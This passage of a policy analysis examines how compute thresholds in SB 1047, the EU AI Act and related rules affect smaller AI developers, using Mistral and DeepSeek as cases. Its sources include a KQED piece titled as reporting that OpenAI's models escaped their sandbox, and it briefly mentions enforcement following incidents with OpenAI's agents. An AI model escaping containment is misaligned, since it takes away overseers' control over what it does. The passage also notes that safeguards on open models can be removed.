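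Supporters said from the start that the bill covered only very expensive models. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the sponsors' campaign, described covered models as ones that "would cost over $100,000,000 to train". But the page was describing the early text, which also covered "other models with similar capabilities", and an efficient developer could have built one of those for much less. Start-ups were right to worry about that version. For companies training their own models, the supporters' claim was not true until June, when the legislature made the $100 million a legal test.

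Other changes answered complaints from smaller companies. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains them. The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, which had put company officers at personal risk, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also dropped a rule that developers and cloud companies must charge every customer the same published prices. Supporters had presented this rule as promoting competition, but start-ups were among those who objected. Young companies often depend on discounts that their suppliers don't offer to everyone.

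### The fear of losing open models

Start-ups and academics who would never train a covered model had a different reason to oppose the bill. Many of them build on open models from much larger companies, and feared that the bill would lead those companies to stop releasing them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would hold original developers responsible for what others did with their models, and that university research would suffer if open models became scarce.

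The argument depends on how SB 1047 divided responsibility between a model's original developer and those who modified it. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have had no duties, whatever changes they made. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor these derived models would cause a catastrophe. A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch for misuse and withdraw access. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can remove the safeguards and the company can't recall the copies, so its safest choice might be to keep the model closed.

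So the rule that protected small developers from direct duties also gave their suppliers a reason to release less. If the responsibility had instead fallen on whoever fine-tuned the model, a developer such as Meta could have released its models with less legal risk, but a ten-person company adapting one would have needed its own safety plan.

The Assembly committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after someone else had fine-tuned it with almost a third of the original compute. According to leaked figures that the committee thought roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. No plausible compute threshold for fine-tuning could separate harmless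 changes in behaviour from harmful ones.

SB 1047's solution was to let regulators adjust the compute threshold from 2027. That might have helped if they found that dangerous changes to a model usually need a lot of compute. If small changes are enough, a lower threshold would only have imposed duties on more of the people who adapt models, and the $10 million spending floor added in August 2024 would have limited how many more.

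The shutdown requirement in SB 1047's final text covered only models and derived models under the developer's own control, so a university that had downloaded a copy could have kept using it. Critics had worried that the requirement would make open release impossible, since nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Some fears about open models rested on a misunderstanding, or on early wording that the legislature later fixed. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes a June amendment that exempted models available under a general open licence.

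The sponsors' reply on responsibility was weaker but still answered much of the objection. Calvin points out that the August amendments replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the ordinary legal standard of reasonable care. A developer also wouldn't have been responsible for harm that a criminal could have done just as easily without its model, or for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An open developer that tested its model and found no serious danger would have had a good defence.

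The final text of SB 1047 may not have covered cheap fine-tuning, the case that worried open developers most. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a model fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Under a literal reading, the original developer would have had no specific duty towards a copy that someone had altered for $500. This was probably a drafting mistake, and a cautious company would not have relied on it.

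It is hard to say how many open models small developers would have lost. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was well below the threshold and would have been exempt, but the bill would have affected the next generation. Small companies often prefer smaller models because they are cheaper to run, but developers make many of those by distilling larger ones. If a company had released a smaller model while keeping its largest one closed, start-ups might have lost little, but university researchers who study the most capable models, including safety researchers, would have lost more.

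SB 1047 would have given developers a legal reason to withhold a model mainly when tests pointed to a serious risk of catastrophe. The bill's purpose was to prevent such releases, so a count of all withheld models would overstate the harm to innovation. The bill would have harmed innovation if companies withheld harmless models because they couldn't prove the models were safe, or because their lawyers didn't want to test the meaning of "reasonable care" in court.

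### Newsom's veto

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so "could give the public a false sense of security", in a passage quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and said that it could hold back useful innovation. The burden on start-ups was not his main objection.

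Start-ups feared that the law would eventually reach them, but Newsom's main objection was that it left out too many models like theirs. To address his criticism, a law would have to cover at least some smaller developers, as the executive order did with its threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models. Alternatively, it could regulate dangerous uses, which would affect small companies that sell AI to hospitals or banks, even if they never train a large model.

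The argument about false security would also count against most laws, since a law against one kind of risk rarely covers every other kind. Legislators could have added a biological threshold later. Newsom was right that compute is a poor guide to the danger of specialised models, but this was a reason to add to SB 1047 more than to reject it. After the veto he convened a group of experts on the subject, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law that Wiener had also written.

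### What evidence the two measures left behind

The executive order was in force for almost 15 months, but there was little chance to observe harm to smaller developers. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 FLOP, came out a month after the revocation. Until then, the main threshold could apply only to companies planning or carrying out a run of that size, and no small developer is known to have been close. If start-ups did well in 2024, that is weak evidence that the order was harmless to them.

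The companies that answered the January 2024 survey knew how many hours they had spent on it. Commerce could have published the total in its proposed rule without revealing any of their secrets, but did not. SIIA and CCIA both cited their members' experience when they called the department's estimate too low, but they gave no hours either. Timesheets from a few members could have settled that question, which took up much of their comments.

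There are no compliance records for SB 1047, but investors could have reacted while the bill was pending, between February and September 2024. Comparing California with other states would probably miss any such reaction, because the bill defined developers without regard to their location. Comparing start-ups that train large models with those that only use them would avoid this problem, but a fall in funding would still be hard to interpret because the bill changed several times in those months. For example, an investor frightened by the performance clause in April had much less reason to worry in July.

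The amendments show that a smaller developer's duties did not depend on the 10^26 threshold alone. The start-up in the example could go from covered to exempt while that number stayed the same. The amendments also suggest that the dispute was about more than direct costs. Li published her essay two months after the $100 million test had exempted nearly every start-up and university from direct duties, and much of it concerned open models. Raising the training threshold would have answered her objection about open models only if it also exempted the large companies that release them.

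## The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a better test of the objection about smaller developers than Biden's order or SB 1047, because Mistral had crossed the Act's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP by 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Biden's order probably never applied to a mid-sized laboratory, and SB 1047 never took effect. The AI Act's duties on model developers began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

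### Duties at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

The Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks well, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk", which could do serious harm across the EU. The rules apply to a model's provider, the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever the company is based.

The Act doesn't define general-purpose models by a numerical threshold, so the Commission set one in its July 2025 guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission allows exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, while a model below the threshold can be if its abilities are unusually broad.

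A training run of this size costs only about $140,000, so the threshold applies to start-ups. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A draft from April 2025 implied a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which would cost $14,000. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that its examples of smaller models, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

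The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines lists the duties that apply above and below that threshold.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
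| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | Yes |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | No | Yes |

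A model qualifies as open-source only if its developer publishes the parameters and lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A ban on commercial use would disqualify the model, but the developer may still sell optional support or a premium version. These terms suit a start-up that gives its model away and earns money from services.

Open developers lose these exemptions when they cross 10^25 FLOP. If a European company trains its next open model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^24, it takes on six new duties, while a closed developer doing the same takes on four. The AI Act therefore gives open developers slightly more reason to stay below the threshold, although most of the cost probably comes from testing and security, which both would have to pay for.

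Most of the required information goes to regulators and business customers, many of which are small companies. The Act guarantees the public only the summary of training content and a list of the models with systemic risk. A start-up that builds a medical product on someone else's model has a right to know what the model can and can't do, and may complain to the Commission if the developer breaks the rules. The Act's transparency duties are more likely to help such companies than to hurt them.

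### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A developer has to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, Article 52 of the Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission. The notice must state the amount of compute and explain how the developer calculated it. This takes little work for a company that has just budgeted at least $14 million for a training run.

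Staying just below the threshold requires more care, because the developer has to keep counting compute during training and after release. If it generates 100 samples of artificial training data and trains on the best ten, the developer has to count the compute for all 100. The permitted error is 30%, so a run planned at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could use 1.04 × 10^25. To be sure of avoiding the duties, a company would have to plan for less than about 7.7 × 10^24.

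A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't have systemic risk. It has to prove this itself, usually by showing with test results or forecasts that the model is not among the most advanced. Promising good safeguards isn't enough. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and end only if it accepts. If the facts later change substantially, the developer has to notify the Commission again.

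This procedure could help mid-sized laboratories more over time. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would have a good argument for an exemption, since xAI had passed 10^26 in early 2025. The effect is a little like raising the threshold, except that each developer has to win its own exemption and pay for the tests and lawyers.

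The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. The developer then has to wait six months before asking for a reassessment. This power makes the threshold less certain for small developers, but it also gives companies less reason to stay just below it, because an unusually capable model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP might bring the same duties.

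### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning typically uses 1% of the original training compute, which for this model would be 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $420,000.

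To reach one third, a company would have to train the whole model on about a third as much text as the original developer did, because fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged. Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B implies that Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so a company fine-tuning it would need more than 5 trillion.

A ten-person company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens of medical text would use about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × 405 × 10^9 × 10^9) and spend roughly $3,400. It would become a provider only if it used over 5,000 times as much text.

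The Commission's first proposal would have covered far more companies. It set the threshold for modifications at a fixed 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines*. That much compute costs less than $5,000, and the company in the example would have reached it with about 1.4 billion tokens. Critics who feared that compute thresholds would affect ordinary fine-tuners were right about the draft, but the final rule resolves nearly all of that concern.

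The company may also not know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't estimate the amount either, it has to use a substitute limit, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Reaching the lower limit costs about $46,000. For a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the limit would fall from $4.2 million to $46,000 because the original developer kept its total secret, which can create duties for small developers that modify the model.

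If the original model didn't have systemic risk, the company only has to document its own changes and new training data, and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model did have systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties in the table.

If the start-up that spends $44 million on 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP trains its own model, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. If it instead fine-tunes an open model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, it has no duties as a provider, because it uses only 16% of the original compute and the one-third rule doesn't apply. SB 1047's final text would have covered the fine-tuned model but not the one trained from scratch. The EU's rules therefore give a well-funded start-up some reason to adapt an existing model, probably an American or Chinese one, instead of training its own.

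The rule's main weakness is that a cheap modification can greatly change a model's behaviour, as the debate over SB 1047 showed. The Commission's research centre has published an outside study on judging modified models by how much their behaviour changes instead. That would be more accurate, but fine-tuners would have to test a model to find out whether they had any duties. A company that spends $3,400 on fine-tuning could easily spend more on the test.

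### Allowances for small firms

The EU defines small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) as those with fewer than 250 employees and either at most €50 million in yearly turnover or at most €43 million in assets. A start-up with 60 employees, few customers and $50 million from investors therefore qualifies as an SME, even if it trains a model above 10^25 FLOP.

The AI Act gives small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) limited help. Its introductory text calls for simpler ways for SMEs to comply, without excessive cost. Article 56 also requires the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models, to take a company's size into account when setting out what the company must report. But neither provision exempts an SME from testing its model or protecting it from theft, which are likely to cost the most.

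The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) concerns only models with systemic risk, and it often requires signatories to use methods at least as good as the state of the art. It allows simpler compliance for SMEs and slightly larger companies, including exemptions from some reporting. That could save a small laboratory paperwork, but most of its fixed costs will remain if it has to test as thoroughly as Google does.

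The Commission offers signatories a simpler way to show that they comply, and possibly lower fines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the main benefit by calling it a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators assume a signatory is obeying the law. The Commission reserves that presumption for formal technical standards. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods and may receive more requests for information. A small developer without a compliance department probably gains more from a ready-made method than OpenAI does.

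About two dozen companies had signed the code of practice by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Germany's Aleph Alpha and several much smaller firms. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Willingness to sign therefore didn't simply increase with company size.

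Small developers face higher maximum fines under the rules on general-purpose models than under the rest of the Act. The maximum for breaking the general-purpose rules is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Elsewhere in the Act, the maximum for SMEs is whichever amount is lower. A start-up with €5 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to €150,000 for breaking the rules on high-risk uses of AI, but up to €15 million for breaking those on general-purpose models.

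The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a start-up three times its yearly turnover. An investor or lawyer judging the worst case would still notice the difference in maximum fines. Lawmakers could remove that difference by applying the lower maximum to SMEs that train general-purpose models, without changing any compute threshold.

The Commission has also promised to give "particular consideration" to the difficulties of developers that had not offered a model with systemic risk before August 2025. This should help a start-up crossing 10^25 FLOP for the first time, but it would equally help a large company that entered the market late.

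### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which sent developers of general-purpose models their first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU, found the requests less simple than their title suggested and describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

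These requests could provide the kind of evidence that Commerce never published about its own survey in the United States. The AI Office could ask each company how many hours it spent on its answers and publish the results by company size. Those results would show whether smaller developers bear a heavier burden relative to their budgets.

So far, the Commission's public warnings have concerned the largest companies. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases and that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). It will therefore probably examine the most capable models first. Smaller developers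 still have to comply, though, and those that expect an eventual inspection can't save much by delaying compliance.

Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the rules. This delay applies to early models from both Mistral and its larger competitors.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed many of the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also extended several allowances for SMEs to "small mid-cap" companies, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. But it kept the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which still appears in the Commission's text of Article 51.

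The high-risk rules depend on what a company uses AI for, so they can apply to a ten-person firm that has never trained a model. Many of the complaints from small companies have been about these rules. ACT, a technology industry association, welcomes the Omnibus in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) because its members had found the high-risk duties disproportionate for small firms. Anyone who measures the AI Act's overall effect on start-ups would combine the cost of these duties with that of the compute thresholds, and would probably attribute too much of the total to the thresholds.

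### Mistral as a test case

Mistral tried to keep binding rules for models out of the Act. In late 2023 it argued that the law should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy then proposed codes of conduct for model developers in place of binding duties. A higher compute threshold would have given Mistral only part of what it wanted. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act, but Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same month.

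Mistral's models have kept growing since the two that Epoch AI estimates were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, according to the European Open Source AI Index. In October 2026, Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token.

The announcement gives no total for training compute, but both methods of estimating it suggest that Mistral Large 4 is above 10^25 FLOP. With 49 billion active parameters, it would reach the threshold after training on about 34 trillion tokens. The Commission's guidelines mention two much smaller models that were trained on 36 trillion.

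Mistral also says it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 40% of that speed, the chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 30 days, and large training runs often last longer. The estimate could be wrong if the chips ran much less efficiently or Mistral used only some of them for most of the run.

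Investors don't seem to have lost interest either. Mistral raised a record €3 billion in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI lève un montant record de 3 milliards d'euros* (2026). A training run at 10^25 FLOP would cost well under 1% of that.

All this is good evidence that the threshold has not stopped Mistral from training large models. It is weaker evidence about how much the Act has burdened Mistral, which might otherwise have released its models sooner or spent more on research. Mistral is also among the European developers least likely to give up, since it has more money than most and many European customers who want a local supplier. A start-up with $50 million would find the same duties much harder to afford.

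The Act had not made Mistral very open by the end of 2025. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. The European Open Source AI Index also lists no information on the data behind Mistral Large 3, although the duty to publish a summary of training content had begun in August. Neither source assessed whether Mistral had obeyed the law, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. Still, the duty had probably not cost Mistral much, since it had led to so little disclosure.

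There are good reasons to want information about Mistral's models. Mistral says that Mistral Large 4 is among the world's five best models on an index of cybersecurity skills. It scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. Several leading closed models scored near zero because they refuse the task. Such skills help people defend computer systems, but they could also help attackers, who can download the model and remove any safeguards.

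Mistral opened a preview of the model on 6 October and said it would hold back the parameters until the end of the month while cybersecurity experts and state authorities tested it. It had released the model for download by 29 October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). The Act requires similar testing above 10^25 FLOP. It added little to Mistral's costs if the company would have held the model back for testing anyway. If Mistral did so because of the Act, the public gained a safety check in return for a delay of about three weeks.

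### Whether the threshold will change

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51 requires it to do so when the number no longer reflects the state of the art. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's introductory text, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an adjustment. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold because it lets more companies cross it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it because they let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

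In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024) predicted that the EU's threshold would require it to regulate far more companies and models than it had anticipated. Epoch AI's count of 33 models by mid-2025 supports this prediction. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which either threshold would cover.

In a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues recommend using compute to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing the number regularly. By that standard the threshold is already too low, although some of the 33 models are old and would no longer rank among the most advanced. The researchers also warn that training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities, partly because newer models improve their answers by doing more computation after training. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to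 raising the threshold, Bertuzzi reported.

The change critics most want is to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would exempt a start-up with $50 million. It would probably exempt Mistral Large 4 as well. At the speed estimated above, Mistral's 3,800 chips would need about ten months to perform 10^26 operations, or about five if Mistral trained the model mostly in a faster 8-bit format. Unless the Commission designated the model separately, Mistral would then have no legal duty to test it for systemic risks, even though the company ranks it among the world's best at finding and fixing security flaws.

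## DeepSeek and what a fixed threshold covers as technology changes

The EU's threshold for stricter duties has stayed at 10^25 FLOP as technology has changed. Cheaper computation brings more developers above the threshold, while better training methods let developers build strong models without reaching it. The best-known example of the second trend is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in December 2024 released a model that competed with leading American ones but was trained with about a third of the threshold amount of compute.

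### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12). That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP.

According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Nearly all of that was for the main run. The figures are consistent with each other and imply that each chip did about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, slightly fewer than a well-run H100, so there is little reason to doubt the cost of the run itself.

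But developing the model cost more than $5.6 million, and a start-up with $6 million could not have repeated the project. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and apparently the training of the DeepSeek R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek-V3 learned to imitate. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $36 million.

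### What the case showed in early 2025

DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that each of those two models took more than ten times as much compute. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, placed DeepSeek-V3 below the most advanced models but called it quite an achievement for a company with limited access to Nvidia's best chips.

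Both sides of the dispute over thresholds could cite DeepSeek. A defender could say that a mid-sized laboratory had competed with the largest ones without crossing 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold had not held it back. A critic could say that the threshold had failed to cover one of the most capable open models in the world. Both are right, but the critic's point is awkward for anyone who wants the threshold to protect smaller developers, because the obvious remedy is to lower it, which could bring more of them under the law.

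EU policymakers considered changing the law after DeepSeek's success, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. A threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek-V3 would have been about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or just over $4 million of computation at $2 per chip-hour, and would have applied to many more developers. At the end of 2023, four notable models were above 10^25 FLOP and 19 were above 10^24, according to the historical data in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

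### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek publishes enough about its models for outsiders to estimate their training compute, which few of its American competitors do. The estimates below use the figures in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and cover only the main training run.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
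| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 43% |

Avoidance probably does not explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run fell just under the threshold. A company trying to stay exempt would have left more room for error, and further training after the main run may well have taken the model over the threshold. DeepSeek also had a simpler reason to limit its compute. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that it "cannot buy the compute it needs".

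DeepSeek's next large model will probably be well above the threshold. 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, relays a report in The Information that the company is training a model with 2 trillion parameters. The article gives a guess of 50 to 60 trillion training tokens. If the model used 49 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, training it on 50 trillion tokens would require 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

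DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, shows how quickly methods improve. Before fine-tuning, it was roughly as good as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released earlier the same year, with less than half the compute. It was slightly better on two coding tests but much worse at recalling facts, scoring 42% against 55% on one test. DeepSeek says the finished model trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. That gap may matter more than the coding scores to a regulator worried about biological weapons.

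DeepSeek (2026) nevertheless considered the smaller model good enough to replace DeepSeek-V4-Pro for paying customers until a larger successor was ready. Osawa reports in *DeepSeek's Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* that DeepSeek released an upgrade in October that came even closer to the leading models.

### Two trends over three years

Epoch AI estimates that the performance of chips per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. If that continues, a dollar will buy 3.4 times as much computation in three years. The price of 10^25 FLOP would fall from $14 million to $4.1 million, and that of 10^26 from $139 million to $41 million. The start-up in the earlier examples, which spends $44 million on 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP today, could then buy 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on the same budget, which would put it over the higher threshold as well.

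Prices may not fall that smoothly, though, as the rise in H100 rents in early 2026 showed.

Algorithmic progress works in the other direction, by reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI found that this amount has halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer three years from now could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today with 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under half the EU's threshold. If the halving time were 14 months, the new model would need 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and would still be covered.

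Other estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studied the cost of running open models and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, found a gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold.

The outlier is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given score, and it relies partly on subjective weights. Developers behind the frontier can copy published methods and train on the outputs of earlier models, so the compute they need may well fall faster than the compute the leaders need. But if it fell 60-fold each year for three years, someone could reproduce today's 10^26 FLOP model for about $600,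 which is hard to believe.

With both trends combined, the start-up could match today's 10^26 FLOP model for about $1.8 million and stay exempt from the EU's stricter duties, or spend its full $44 million and have to comply. Epoch AI describes the combined gain as "effective compute", meaning actual compute multiplied by the improvement in efficiency. By that measure, the $44 million model would be equivalent to one trained with about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP using today's methods. That is five times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of.

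### Forecasts and counts of covered models

More models cross a fixed threshold because computing prices have fallen and developers spend more. Spending has grown much faster than prices have fallen. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about as much as the company spends on computing in 31 hours.

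*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025, forecast the number of models above each threshold in three steps:

1. It projected the total compute available for AI, which it expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This was a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold.
2. It assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.
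3. It divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of it.

The forecast comes from running this calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, such as the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest run. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

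| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

So far the forecast for 10^25 FLOP looks accurate. Epoch AI's count of 33 models in mid-2025 is almost exactly halfway between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Only two models on that list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI called the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4 has since raised the count above 10^26 FLOP to at least three, the low end of the range forecast for the end of 2025.

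Epoch AI's list ends in mid-2025, so it can't be used to confirm the figures for 2026. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months, which fits the forecast increase of 32 that year.

The model also reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the forecasters had fitted it to data from those years. Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is close to the 24 in the table, but both forecasts use the same database, so an error in it would affect both. The ranges are also wide, with Epoch AI's scenarios for 2027 running from about 10 models to about 80.

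### How many of these developers are small

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Nvidia, Huawei, ByteDance, xAI and the Saudi oil company Aramco had eight between them. The remaining six models, or 18%, came from Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, the three developers closest to being mid-sized laboratories. None of the 12 developers was a university group or a company that only adapts other people's models.

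If mid-sized laboratories kept an 18% share and still had two models each, about 30 of the 165 models expected by the end of 2028 would come from 15 such laboratories. This estimate is probably too low. By then, a developer will need far less money than today to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the same forecast expects about three models above 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times that threshold.

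The database behind the forecast also misses many less prominent models. It includes only models that are widely used, highly cited, expensive, historically important or among the best on some test. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met these criteria. A model slightly above 10^25 FLOP could be just as obscure in 2028. Smaller developers probably train most of the less prominent models, so the count is least reliable for them.

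Developers will have no duties in the EU for some of the counted models, though. The forecast includes models that companies offer only in China, as well as image and video generators that may not be general-purpose.

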